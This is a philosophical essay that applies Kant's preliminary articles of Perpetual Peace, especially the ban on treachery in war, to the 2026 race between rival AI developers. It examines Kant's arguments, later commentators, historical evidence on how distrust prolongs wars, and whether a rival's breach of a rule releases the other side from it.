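# Kant's Preliminary Articles of Perpetual Peace as Limits on Conduct Toward Rival AI Developers

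## Kant's six preliminary articles and the contest between AI developers

*Toward Perpetual Peace* is a short essay on international politics by the German philosopher Immanuel Kant, published in 1795. Kant asked what would have to change within and between states for war to end permanently. His answer, which made the essay famous, was republican government in every state, a federation of states, and a right of foreigners to visit. Before giving this answer, he listed six practices that states must give up while they still have no common law above them. He called these prohibitions the preliminary articles, and the sixth concerns conduct during war.

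The companies that train the most capable AI models are in a hard commercial race, not a war, and several of their leaders say publicly that it is going too fast. A binding agreement to slow it would need the consent of the rivals themselves. Kant's states had a similar problem, since each had to decide how to treat an opponent with whom it would later have to negotiate. No published study of the preliminary articles seems to have made this comparison, so it needs to be argued for, and it may fail in places.

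### The six articles

Kant wrote the essay as a mock treaty. Luigi Caranti, in *The Kantian Federation*, notes that it follows the usual structure of international treaties of the time, with preliminary articles, definitive articles, supplements and an appendix. Diplomats often signed preliminary articles first, to stop the fighting, and a definitive treaty some months later, as Britain and the United States did in 1782 and 1783.

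Kant jokingly took the title "Perpetual Peace" from a Dutch innkeeper's sign, which showed a graveyard above the words. He then adds a lawyerly saving clause, arguing that since practical politicians think a theorist's ideas harmless, they should be consistent and not accuse him of endangering the state. The joking tone did not hurt the essay's reception. Caranti calls it probably the greatest literary success of Kant's life, and it had reached its tenth edition by the time Kant died, nine years after its publication.

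The articles themselves are serious. Scholars cite them by volume and page of the Prussian Academy's edition of Kant's works, so that 8:343 means page 343 of volume 8. In substance, Kant, in *Toward Perpetual Peace*, lays down the following:

1. A peace settlement is not valid if a party secretly keeps back some matter for a future war (8:343).
2. No state may acquire another independent state, large or small, by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift (8:344).
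3. States shall gradually abolish their standing armies (8:345).
4. No state may contract debts in connection with its foreign affairs (8:345).
5. No state may interfere by force in the constitution and government of another (8:346).
6. No state at war may commit hostilities that would make mutual trust impossible in a future peace, such as employing assassins or poisoners, breaching a surrender, or inciting treason within the enemy state (8:346).

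Kant gives reasons for each article. The first addresses a case in which two states are too exhausted to go on fighting, and one signs a peace while secretly keeping an old claim that it means to revive at the first good opportunity. Kant calls this *reservatio mentalis*, an undisclosed intention not to be bound by part of what one signs. Such a treaty is only a cease-fire, because peace means the end of all hostilities. Kant thinks that a real settlement wipes out every existing cause of war, including causes that the parties do not yet know about and that someone might later find in an archive (8:343–344).

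The second and fifth articles both protect the independence of a people. For Kant, a state is a society of human beings whom nobody but the state itself may command. Unlike the ground on which it stands, it cannot be owned, so a ruler who buys or inherits a state treats a moral person as a thing. Kant objects to hiring out troops under the same article, because a prince who rents his subjects to fight somebody else's enemy uses them up like objects (8:344–345). On forcible interference, he rejects the excuse that a badly governed country sets a bad example to its neighbours, because a bad example injures nobody and may even serve as a warning. He allows an outside power to help one side only if a state has broken into two parts that each claim the whole, since there is then no single constitution to interfere with. Until the struggle has gone that far, intervention violates the rights of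 a people "merely struggling with its own internal infirmity" and makes the autonomy of every state insecure (8:346).

Kant's articles on standing armies and war debts deal with competition between states, and they are where he sounds most like a modern writer on arms races. An army that is always ready threatens neighbouring states, which enlarge their own armies, and this growth has no natural limit. Eventually the cost of staying armed in peacetime becomes a heavier burden than a short war, and states attack to be rid of it. Kant exempts citizens who periodically and voluntarily train to defend their country. He adds that a hoard of treasure would have the same effect as an army, and would provoke preemptive attacks if other states could tell how large it was (8:345). He objects to war debt because it makes war easy to begin. He accepts borrowing for roads, new settlements or grain stores,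 but not for the struggle between powers, because credit can give one state a war chest larger than the wealth of all the others combined, and its eventual bankruptcy would drag innocent states down too. Those states may therefore ally against it (8:345–346).

The sixth article differs from the rest in its form. Kant states a test, whether an act would make later trust impossible, then gives four examples followed by "etc." The examples are therefore not exhaustive, and anyone applying the rule elsewhere has to work from the test. Another English version, Kant's *Perpetual Peace*, has "breach of capitulation" where the first has "breach of surrender". A capitulation was the agreement under which a garrison surrendered, and an army breached it by, for example, killing men it had promised to spare. Kant calls all four examples "dishonorable stratagems" and objects to them because no peace could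 be concluded without some remaining trust in the enemy.

### Preliminary and definitive articles

The six preliminary articles would not bring lasting peace, even if every state obeyed them all. Kant argues at the start of his second section (8:348–349) that neighbours without a common law are in a state of war even when they are not fighting, because each is a constant threat to the others. Refraining from hostilities does not guarantee peace, so they have to establish it. The three definitive articles describe how: every state is to have a republican constitution, free states are to form a federation, and every state is to recognise the right of foreigners to visit.

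The definitive articles call for institutions that do not yet exist. Until those institutions exist, the preliminary articles forbid certain acts and practices between parties who have no court to settle their quarrels. On Caranti's reading, these prohibitions make it easier to move to lawful relations, or at least keep matters from deteriorating beyond repair in the meantime.

One difficulty for that reading is that Kant mocks Grotius, Pufendorf and Vattel, the great writers on the law of war, as "sorry comforters" whose codes never stopped a state from fighting, yet his ban on poisoners looks very much like something from one of those codes. Caranti replies that the jurists were content to regulate war, while Kant regulates it only to prepare for abolishing it, as an anaesthetic prepares a patient for surgery. A rule may have the same content in both, but Kant ties its purpose to the peace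 that is supposed to follow. This seems right for the sixth article, whose wording refers to a future peace. The rule can therefore be carried over to another field only if something there plays the part of that peace.

Caranti adds that the preliminary articles would still apply once the definitive ones were in force. Kant eventually settled for a voluntary league of states that could not coerce its members, and he admitted that hostility could always break out again under it. The preliminary articles therefore continue to apply wherever nobody can enforce the peace.

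### Strict prohibitions and prohibitions with latitude

Kant sorts the six articles by how strictly they bind (8:347). Articles 1, 5 and 6 are *leges strictae*, strict laws. They hold "irrespective of circumstances", and a state violating one must stop immediately. Articles 2, 3 and 4 are *leges latae*, laws with latitude. A ruler may delay carrying them out, depending on circumstances, so long as he does not lose sight of the purpose for which the delay is allowed.

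Kant's example comes from the second article. If a state has acquired a smaller neighbour through marriage or purchase, it ought to give the neighbour back its freedom. Kant lets the ruler wait, because a hasty restoration could defeat its own purpose, but he does not let the ruler postpone it to a date that will never come, or *ad calendas graecas*, as the emperor Augustus liked to say. The calends were the first day of a Roman month, and the Greeks had none, so a debt due on the Greek calends would never be paid.

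This latitude is narrow in two ways. A ruler may delay only to serve the rule's own purpose, so he may not keep the province because he likes its taxes. The latitude also covers only the undoing of old acquisitions and does not allow a state to buy another one now. Kant says expressly that the manner of acquisition is prohibited from now on, but that possession may continue for a time if every state regarded it as lawful when the ruler acquired it.

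In a long footnote (8:347–348), Kant tries to say what kind of permission this is, and complains that legislators usually write permissions into law by laying down a ban and then adding exceptions, "unless no. 1, no. 2, no. 3", as cases arise. He would have preferred them to derive the conditions from a principle and include them in the formula of the law from the start. He also regrets that a prize competition on a related problem, how to write property contracts so unambiguous that nobody could sue over them, was abandoned so quickly. Anyone who has followed corporate safety policies will recognize the difference between a rule that contains its conditions from the start and one that gains exceptions over time.

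Kant gives no general reason for drawing the line where he does. A plausible one is that the second, third and fourth articles concern existing conditions (territories held, armies raised, debts owed), which take time to undo and which a state might undo badly. Poisoning a general or signing a treaty in bad faith is a single act, so a ruler can comply immediately by not doing it.

### The rival developers at the end of 2026

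Frontier developers are the few organisations that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. News reports most often compare three American companies: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind builds Gemini. Microsoft and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also compete, and Chinese companies such as Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, are close behind.

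Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed on top for long. It also cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that models anyone can download trail closed ones by about four months on average. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. When leads are this short, a company that delays by a few weeks can lose its place.

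AI developers compete for several prizes. The commentator M.G. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do), AI that improves itself, talented staff, the best models, and sometimes just the best test scores. Developers also compete for customers, who have become hard to keep. Morningstar analysts, cited by Hürriyet Daily News, found that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its last reported quarter came from models less than six months old, so a developer that skips a release soon loses revenue.

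AI developers also compete for capital and chips. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the largest such offering in history. Since late 2025, Anthropic has also committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, regardless of how its business performs. Hürriyet Daily News notes that Google is at once Anthropic's competitor, shareholder, supplier and reseller.

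Several leaders of competing AI developers say the race should slow. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Within days, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk had publicly agreed. But ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump as obstacles to acting on that agreement.

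The calls came again on 30 November, from more companies. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint from Axios, reports that Amodei and Altman published new proposals within hours of each other. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman said there was no way forward without regulation. None of this means they want to stop AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a halt or a pause infeasible and undesirable.

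So far the agreement is mostly verbal. In August Siegler could find no formal agreement to slow down. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House at the end of September, but Ya Libnan observes that by 30 November there were no new laws and no real enforcement. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismisses Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot. Whether or not he is right, rivals cannot easily tell how much a call for restraint is motivated by caution and how much by the hope of gaining an advantage.

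The developers feel the same doubt about one another. In its share prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors that do not adopt similar ones. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman write that they make important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". They mention that OpenAI put itself at a real competitive disadvantage in September by pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models. A company in that position may fairly make some of its restraint depend on what the others do, and it would be strange to ask it to fall behind indefinitely for a rule that nobody else keeps. But Kant's strict prohibitions make no exception for a state whose enemy breaks them. Which limits on conduct toward a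 rival hold even if the rival ignores them?

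## Why some acts are forbidden even against an enemy

To know which limits still hold against a rival who ignores them, an AI developer needs to know what the limits are for. Kant defends the sixth preliminary article, which covers conduct during war, in a single paragraph (8:346–347) that mixes claims about law and psychology with guesses about how wars develop. Some of these are stronger than others, so it helps to assess them separately.

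### The argument step by step

Put in order, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. States have no court above them, so nobody can decide with legal authority which side in a war is right.
2. A war between them therefore ends either by agreement or by extermination.
3. Enemies can reach an agreement only if each keeps some trust in the other's "manner of thinking".
4. The means that the sixth article forbids, such as assassination and breach of surrender, destroy that trust, and states that take them up will go on using them in peacetime.
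5. A war of extermination is wrong in all circumstances.
6. Whatever leads to such a war is therefore wrong in all circumstances too.

The German word behind "manner of thinking" is *Denkungsart*, which means the principles a person steadily acts on, more than his opinions of the moment. To trust an enemy in this sense, a general only has to believe that the enemy means the terms he sends with an envoy. The general can still dislike him, think his cause unjust, and expect him to attack when he has the chance.

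Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez (2025), in *Kant's Spies*, reconstruct the argument in eight steps, with more attention to espionage, which Kant mentions here only in passing. They add that a war might go on to the end because each side believes that it is in the right and that only force can settle the matter. This connects the missing court to the danger of extermination. Two neighbours who both claim a field can go to court, and the loser usually survives, even if angry. Without a court, neither has much reason to accept that losing a fight settles who owns the field.

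### Agreement or extermination

Kant says that neither side in a war can be an unjust enemy, because calling a state one would be a verdict and there is no court to give it. Nor can a state wage war to punish another, because only a superior can punish. The outcome of the war decides who was right, much as people once took the result of a trial by combat for the judgment of God (8:346–347).

Taken literally, this is hard to accept, because Germany was wrong to invade Poland in 1939 whether or not a court ruled on it. But the argument only requires that neither side have the authority to impose its verdict on the other. That is still largely the case, since today's international courts mostly depend on the consent of states and have no police of their own.

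A well-meaning state could not end the lawless condition between states by force. Kleingeld (2006), in *Kant's Theory of Peace*, traces how Kant wanted a federation with power to coerce its members in the 1780s but later settled for a voluntary league. She argues that a state, unlike individuals leaving a lawless condition, already has a legal order to lose, so forcing it into a federation against its will would override the autonomy of the citizens who make its laws. States may therefore have to live without a common judge for a very long time, and the rules for that period need to be more than a stopgap.

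The claim that wars end by agreement or extermination is the weakest in the list. In *The Battle of the Lexicons*, McMahan (2021) imagines a state that could defeat an aggressor but would almost certainly be attacked again, because the aggressor's institutions rest on an expansionist ideology. To be safe, the victim would have to occupy the aggressor for a time, disarm it and give it a new government and constitution, as the United States did in Japan between 1945 and 1947. McMahan uses the case against a different claim, that defensive war merely protects each state's independence. But it is also awkward for Kant, because the Americans neither exterminated the Japanese nor negotiated a peace with them as equals.

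Kant gives a partial answer in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where he rules out wars of subjugation as well as wars of extermination. If a conqueror absorbs or enslaves a people, their state ceases to exist, even if every one of them survives. This covers annexation but not the occupation of Japan, which remained a state and regained its independence in 1952.

Japan surrendered in August 1945 on terms that the Allies had published at Potsdam in July, which included a promise that disarmed soldiers could go home. Its government would have had much less reason to surrender if it had been certain that the Allies would kill those soldiers. Even a surrender called unconditional depends on what the losers believe about the winners. So a weaker version of Kant's claim still holds, and it is enough for the rest of his argument: a war stops short of destruction only if at least one side relies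 on the other's word or restraint.

### Trust and the acts that destroy it

Enemies often make agreements without trusting each other much. They can hold territory as security, exchange hostages, or ask a third power to guarantee the terms. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes doubted that promises were worth anything without a power to enforce them. In a passage quoted by Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez, he describes kings in the "posture of gladiators", with forts and guns on their borders and spies among their neighbours. Kant agreed that states lived without law among themselves, but he rejected a world sovereign. According to Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez, he relied instead on republican government, a voluntary federation and mutual trust, which has to replace some of the enforcement that police provide inside a state.

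Hugo Grotius, one of the jurists Kant mocked, had already argued that peace depends on good faith. He advised people to stay on their guard against an enemy but still keep faith with him, because otherwise "we should have no Hopes of Peace". Yet Grotius thought that the general consent of nations made spying lawful, while Kant forbade it. To get from the need for good faith to his list of forbidden means, Kant needs a further claim about which acts destroy trust.

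Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez also ask what kind of trust is involved. If trusting an enemy just means predicting that he will comply, then moderate distrust may serve peace better, because a distrustful state checks. They use this point to defend some espionage. But Kant is concerned with an earlier stage, and verification can replace less of the trust needed to begin talking than of the trust needed to keep an agreement. Inspectors can enter a country only after somebody has agreed to let them in, and before that somebody had to cross the lines with a proposal and return safely.

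Among Kant's examples, breach of surrender fits his argument best. A besieger who kills a garrison he promised to spare gives the next one good reason to fight to the last, and he will find it hard to end later sieges with promises, even sincere ones. But a poisoner need not have made any promise, and inciting treason encourages the enemy's subjects to break faith with their own ruler without breaking a promise to the enemy. Kant must therefore mean something broader than broken promises, presumably what such acts reveal about the principles of those who order them.

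Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez collect some modern evidence on assassination. Tobias Kelly, and Ron Dudai and Hillel Cohen, argue that Israel's targeted killings have weeded out moderate and conciliatory positions among Palestinians, who now treat such positions as collaboration. William Tobey warns that the killing of Iranian nuclear scientists may have hurt the chances of a negotiated solution by raising hostility and mistrust inside the nuclear programme. These are judgements by people who know the conflicts, not measurements, and both conflicts already involved plenty of mistrust. They still suggest that assassination can make peace harder by weakening the people on the other side who would have argued for it, a mechanism Kant leaves out.

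Kant also claims that these "diabolical arts" would not stay within the boundaries of war. He does not say how they would spread, but a state that has trained poisoners and paid traitors still has them when the war is over, and they are skilled at going unnoticed. Jeremy Waldron, whom Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez quote, says that being an assassin becomes part of a person's character, which cannot be put aside as soon as the circumstances that called for it have passed.

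Still, Kant says that the forbidden means lead *inevitably* to a war of extermination, and history does not support this. Both sides used poison gas on a large scale in the First World War. They then made peace, and in 1925 many of the same governments signed the Geneva Protocol against its use. When they fought each other again in Europe, they largely did not use gas on the battlefield. Gas is not quite what Kant meant by poisoners, but the example shows that states can use a terrible weapon, make peace and then give it up.

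The exception matters because the last step of the argument depends on the word "inevitably". Kant says a war of extermination would destroy both parties and all right, and could bring perpetual peace only "over the great graveyard of humanity". Few people would dispute that such a war is wrong, so if poisoning always led to one, poisoning would always be wrong. But if poisoning only makes such a war more likely, an absolute ban does not follow. Driving puts pedestrians at risk, for example, and governments regulate it without forbidding it.

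The strictness of the ban also puzzles Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez. Kant allows a ruler to temporarily keep a state he has acquired as if it were private property, and they think this could be as bad for peace as spying, or worse. They explain the difference with the political theorist Elisabeth Ellis's idea of provisional right. As long as nobody has final authority over states, an unjust arrangement may be tolerable if it leaves open the way to a lawful condition. A ruler who treats the state as his property may still reform it, whereas the forbidden means are supposed to close the way. The explanation fits Kant's text well, but it depends on the same doubtful claim about what these means do.

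A defender of the ban could drop "inevitably" and argue instead from the absence of a judge. Each state at war would have to decide for itself when poisoning was worth the risk, and nearly every state at war thinks its own cause just and its own danger exceptional. If the rule allowed exceptions, states would soon claim one in nearly every war. This is a decent argument for an absolute rule. It requires only that the means be dangerous and that states judge badly in their own cause, though it still depends on a claim about how states behave.

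### Unfit to be citizens

Kant also argues in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (§57, 6:347) that a state under attack may defend itself by any means except those that would make its subjects unfit to be citizens. Using such means would also make the state unfit to count as a person among states, with the same rights as the others. The means he rules out are using the state's own subjects as spies, using subjects or even foreigners as assassins or poisoners, and spreading false reports. He is inclined to count snipers "who lie in wait to ambush individuals" among the assassins.

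In the essay Kant was concerned with what the enemy would think, whereas in §57 he is concerned with what a state does to its own people. He therefore condemns even a poisoning that nobody discovers. It doesn't reduce the enemy's trust, but the state has still made one of its citizens a poisoner.

On Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez's reading of Kant, a state may turn its citizens into soldiers but not into spies. Citizens have a duty to uphold the lawful condition they live in, so the sovereign may call on them to defend it, but only by legitimate means. A means that cannot be public, such as spying, is not legitimate, so a sovereign who orders it uses his citizens as mere tools. This is true even if they volunteer. Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez compare the volunteer spy to a man who sells himself into slavery. Kant considers that contract void because only persons can make contracts, and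 the slave would no longer be a person.

Comparing a spy to a slave seems strained, since a retired spy can vote, sit on a jury and be held to his contracts, none of which a slave can do. Kant's list also does not quite fit his reason for it. If he objected only to the corruption of citizens, a state could hire foreigners to do its poisoning, but Kant expressly rules that out. He gives a further reason at the end of the passage, where he says all the forbidden means would destroy the trust needed for a lasting peace.

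The point about citizens still has some force. A government that teaches its officials to deceive foreigners must also rely on those officials at home, where they may deceive people too. But this risk also varies between institutions, and it would be hard to derive an absolute ban from it alone.

### What the ban rests on

Commentators disagree about what kind of wrong Kant has in mind. Toni Erskine, whose work on intelligence ethics Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez discuss, explains Kant's opposition to spying by the categorical imperative, the supreme principle of his ethics. One version of it requires people to act only on principles that could hold as universal laws. Erskine follows the philosopher Onora O'Neill in arguing that deceit fails this test, because if everybody deceived others whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe anybody and deceit would be impossible. Another version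 forbids using people merely as means. The victim of a deception cannot consent to the deceiver's plan, because once he knew about it he would no longer be deceived. Erskine notes that Kant also appeals to trust between enemies, but she regards that as "ancillary".

Her derivation would make the ban independent of predictions about how enemies react, but it seems to forbid too much. A general who leaves campfires burning in an empty camp also deceives the enemy without consent. Such ruses have always been part of war, and neither of Kant's lists mentions camouflage or feints, although his ban on spreading false reports comes close. If ordinary deceit were the whole problem, Kant should have banned these tricks as well.

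Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez think Erskine has the order of importance wrong. They trace the ban on spying to Kant's political philosophy and its duty to keep a lawful peace possible. States ought to leave their lawless condition, so even at war they have to behave like parties who may one day settle their disputes by law. If every state used such means whenever it thought it needed them for protection, none could count on the others to keep a promise to settle disputes by law. They link this to Kant's publicity test, on which a plan that can succeed only in secret is unjust. They do not deny that Kant's ethics could also support an objection to spying.

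Kant's texts support readings that treat trust as important. He mentions it in the wording of the sixth article, in his explanation of that article and again in §57 of *The Metaphysics of Morals*. There he also says that right during war must consist in fighting on principles that always leave it possible to enter a lawful condition.

The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein also starts from the lawless condition between states, but he puts less weight on what enemies will later feel about each other. In *Kant and the Law of War*, he argues that war has a morality of its own because it is wrong in a way that other disasters are not. An earthquake also kills people and destroys cities, but war, as he explains in the University of Toronto interview *'Completely misunderstood'*, is "the condition in which force decides everything", so the side that wins need not be the side that is right.

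In the chapter *Ius In Bello I* (2021), Ripstein applies this to perfidy, the legal term for treachery in war. His central example is a false surrender. Kant calls such conduct "wrong in the highest degree" because its principle makes rightful relations between nations impossible. Ripstein concludes that perfidy is a wrong specific to war, not just an especially bad lie.

Kant seems to be forbidding acts that would destroy the means enemies have of ending a fight, such as misuse of the white flag. The flag is one of the few ways two armies can stop letting force decide between them. Soldiers who raise it to shoot whoever comes to accept their surrender are using a means of ending the fight as a weapon. If armies generally did this, the flag would no longer offer a way out. A feint does not have this effect, because the enemy was never entitled to rely on where the troops appeared to be going.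 The modern law of war draws much the same line, allowing ruses such as feints but forbidding perfidy such as false surrender.

The rules of war bind both sides, whatever their cause, so perfidy is wrong whether the aggressor or the defender commits it. Ripstein compares these rules to others that bind people who are doing something they should not be doing at all. The rules of the road still apply to somebody who drives without a licence, and somebody who kidnaps a child still has to look after the child.

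This explains the ban on treachery better than Erskine's account does, because it does not also rule out the campfires. It also supports an absolute ban without requiring a forecast, since the principle behind a false surrender is incompatible with lawful relations whether or not a particular false surrender prolongs the war. It covers the rest of Kant's list less well. A cook who poisons a general has not misused a white flag, and one has to stretch the idea of a way out of the fight quite far to cover the poisoning.

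Kutz (2021), in *Rules for Wrongdoers*, asks whether Ripstein emphasizes the value of a negotiated peace too much and the breach of trust itself too little. Suppose a unit is about to be wiped out, the war is nearly over and there is nothing left to negotiate. If its soldiers fake a surrender and shoot the men who come to take them prisoner, the victims have a complaint that is not mainly about future relations between nations. Ripstein can reply that he is judging the principle of the act, not its effects. But Kutz seems right that some of the wrong is done to the people who were betrayed.

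Kant's own theory of right uses some empirical facts, so an account of the ban is not truer to him just because it uses none. In the essay on peace, he says that all people who can influence one another must belong to some civil constitution (8:349). Whether they can is an empirical question, so beings who lived on separate planets and never met would not need a common law.

However, some facts hold in every war, such as that people share one planet. Others change from case to case, such as whether poisoning a particular general will ruin a particular negotiation, and a minister who has the means to do it is a bad judge of that. Kant could therefore base the ban on a general fact about human beings, that those who have been betrayed under a white flag tend to shoot at the next one, without letting each state make its own forecast in every campaign. The ban would then depend on whether that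 general fact is true.

Rossi (2015), in *Peacemaking and Victory*, argues that states could adopt all six preliminary articles out of calculating prudence while still reserving the right to put their own interests first, and that only the definitive articles, which establish peace, require the moral conviction that there shall be no war. This plausibly explains why a selfish state might accept the preliminary articles. It does not explain why the sixth should hold regardless of circumstances, because a state that keeps a rule out of prudence will drop it when the calculation changes.

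### How distrust has prolonged wars

If the ban rests even partly on a prediction about trust, evidence can strengthen or weaken it. In *How Wars End* (2009), the best-known study of the question, the political scientist Dan Reiter distinguishes two things that keep wars going. States may disagree about which of them is stronger, a disagreement that fighting gradually settles. They may also fear that the enemy will break any settlement as soon as it has recovered, and they learn very little about this from battle. Reiter argues that when this fear is strong enough, a state may refuse limited terms and fight for absolute victory, even when the war is going badly, because a conquered or disarmed enemy cannot break a promise.

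Reiter tests this on more than twenty decisions from several wars. After France fell in June 1940, Britain had no obvious way to win, and might well have asked for terms if its government had looked only at the battlefield. Reiter argues that it refused because British leaders did not believe Hitler would keep an agreement. Hitler had occupied Prague in March 1939, less than six months after promising at Munich that he had no further territorial demands. In the American Civil War, Abraham Lincoln raised the Union's demands in 1862, after a discouraging summer, by announcing that he would free the slaves in the rebel states. Reiter attributes this partly to the fear that a compromise peace would not last.

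He also studied cases in which distrust did not lead to a fight for total victory. Finland accepted a harsh peace from the Soviet Union in March 1940, although it had good reason to distrust Stalin, because it had no hope of defeating him. In Korea, the Americans went north in the autumn of 1950 to destroy a regime that could otherwise attack again. After China entered the war, total victory would have required too great a sacrifice, so they settled for an armistice not far from the old border. States can come to terms with enemies they distrust if they cannot win or if winning would demand too much. Sometimes they get their security from holding defensible territory instead of relying on the enemy's promise.

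Reiter's cases are good support for one part of Kant's argument, that doubt about an enemy's word can turn a limited war into a war for total victory. They don't show that it leads to extermination. Total victory falls far short of that, and West Germany and Japan were allies of the United States within about ten years of their defeat. The distrust in these cases also came mostly from broken agreements, aggressive aims and the expectation of another attack. The British cabinet, for example, did not need evidence of poisoning to distrust Hitler's promises. Reiter's evidence therefore bears more directly on breach of surrender and treaties signed in bad faith than on the use of assassins and poisoners. For those, Kant's argument rests on the judgements about Israel and Iran, which are weaker evidence.

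Writers with no particular loyalty to Kant's system have reached a similar rule. Francis Lieber, a German-born jurist, drafted a code of conduct for the Union army, which the War Department issued in April 1863. Article 16 of the Lieber Code excludes cruelty, torture and poison from military necessity. It permits deception but not perfidy, and it ends with a clause against "any act of hostility which makes the return to peace unnecessarily difficult". John Rawls, the American political philosopher, writes in §58 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that since the aim of war is a just peace, the means used "must not destroy the possibility of peace". He imagines representatives of nations choosing principles without knowing how strong their own nation is, so that none can tailor the rules to its advantage. He also objects to means that encourage contempt for human life, because that contempt would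 endanger everyone, including the side that uses them.

Lieber's general clause is weaker than Kant's. It lets an officer make peace harder, so long as he does not do so *unnecessarily*, and a determined officer can usually find a necessity. But Lieber's code bans poison and perfidy by name, with no exception for necessity. The evidence supports these absolute bans better than it supports Kant's claim that every forbidden means leads to extermination. The case for an absolute ban is strongest for treachery, because an enemy who has been shot at under a white flag might not send anyone out to meet the next one.

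## Whether a rival's breach releases you from the rule

Suppose an army accepts a surrender under a white flag and loses forty men to hidden riflemen. A week later the enemy surrounds one of the army's outposts, and an officer there proposes a false surrender of his own. He can fairly say that the enemy broke the rule first and has already done most of the damage to trust. On the reciprocity view, a rule binds one party only while the other keeps it, so he is free to go ahead. On the unconditional view, the ban on treachery still binds him, because the sixth article protects the possibility of peace and a second false surrender would damage that further.

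### The case for reciprocity

When only one side follows a rule, the side that breaks it gains an advantage. An army that fakes surrenders captures outposts from an army that refuses to, and the army that refuses may lose the war as well. Hobbes thought that a man who kept his promises where nobody else did would only "make himself a prey to others". It seems unfair to expect this of anyone, and it is hard to see how keeping one's word helps peace if the side that does so doesn't survive.

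Unconditional restraint also removes a deterrent, because a general who knows that his enemy will never answer in kind has one less reason to obey the rule. Fear of retaliation probably helped keep the armies of the Second World War from using gas against each other in Europe, though historians also give other reasons, such as doubts about whether gas was worth the trouble. Churchill warned publicly in 1942 that Britain would use gas against German cities if Germany gassed the Russians. Britain and France had also joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925 on the condition that it would no longer bind them toward an enemy who broke it.

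The political scientist Robert Axelrod gave the argument a more general form in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He invited experts to submit computer programs to two tournaments of a repeated game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. One of the simplest entries, tit for tat, won both. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move, so it never cheats first but does not let a cheat keep profiting. It also copies mistakes, so if one of two such players cheats by accident, they can go on punishing each other in turn indefinitely.

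Kant accepts something like reciprocity in another context. *Kant on Just War and 'Unjust Enemies'* (Shell 2005) quotes a passage from §42 of *The Metaphysics of Morals* in which he says that nobody has to leave another's possessions alone if the other "gives him no symmetrical assurance" of the same restraint. Kant adds that a person need not wait until he has suffered a loss, since he can observe in himself how much people like to get the better of one another.

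This cannot be all of Kant's view, however. The sixth article applies between states at war, which have no court above them and have given each other no assurance of the kind §42 describes. If lack of assurance released a state from the rule, the article would never bind anyone, even before either side had broken it.

### What a cheat loses by cheating

Kant avoids this result in the same section of *The Metaphysics of Morals*. He says that people who fight each other in a lawless condition do each other no injustice, because whatever holds for one holds for the other. But they do wrong "in the highest degree" by wanting to stay in a condition where nobody's rights are secure. Shell describes this as an injury to right itself rather than to the opponent.

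In a footnote, Kant applies the distinction to the case of the outpost. He says that an enemy who promises a garrison safe passage and then mistreats the men as they march out cannot complain of being wronged if his opponent later plays the same trick on him. Yet both do wrong in the highest degree, because they deprive the concept of right of all validity and hand everything over to violence (6:307–308).

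So for Kant, an enemy who breaks the rule can't complain when you break it in return, but the rule still binds you. Similarly, a shopkeeper who pays his neighbour in forged banknotes can't complain when he gets one back, but the second note is still a forgery, and other people have to use the currency. In war, those people are the soldiers on both sides who may later need someone to believe their surrender, and the civilians waiting for the fighting to stop.

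Kant may even concede too much here. He treats the enemy as a single person who cheated and is then cheated, but the soldiers who walk out to accept a false surrender are seldom those who staged the last one, and they may never have heard of it. If Kutz is right that treachery also wrongs the soldiers it betrays, it wrongs these soldiers whatever their comrades did.

### Rules that bind whoever began the war

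In most wars, the first breach is the attack itself. An aggressor should not be fighting at all, so it may seem to have no claim to the protection of rules about how to fight. Hartley Shawcross, the British prosecutor at Nuremberg, argued similarly that soldiers in an unlawful war were no better than a "lawless robber band".

Ripstein replies in *Rules for Wrongdoers* that the rules of war add prohibitions and grant no permissions. An aggressor's soldiers should not be fighting at all, and a law against shooting prisoners adds a further prohibition without permitting them to shoot anyone else. The rules can therefore apply to both sides without treating both causes as equally good.

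Ripstein's main example is perfidy, such as a false surrender, because it "appropriates the possibility of peace as a weapon of war". He therefore counts it as the same wrong on either side, even when the defender has a good cause.

This settles only whether a defender may use treachery because the other side began the war. An army that has itself suffered treachery has a different excuse, but Ripstein's reasoning seems to cover that too. If treachery is wrong because it turns the means of ending a war into a weapon, it is still wrong when the enemy did it first.

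McMahan, in his commentary in the same volume, fundamentally disagrees with Ripstein. He argues that what matters is whether a person is morally liable to attack, and that just and unjust combatants cannot obey the rules of war equally. If an aggressor's soldiers are liable to be killed anyway, it is not obvious what they lose when a defender kills them by a trick. Part of what is wrong with the trick is that it also harms people who are not liable to harm, such as the defender's own soldiers who later try to surrender.

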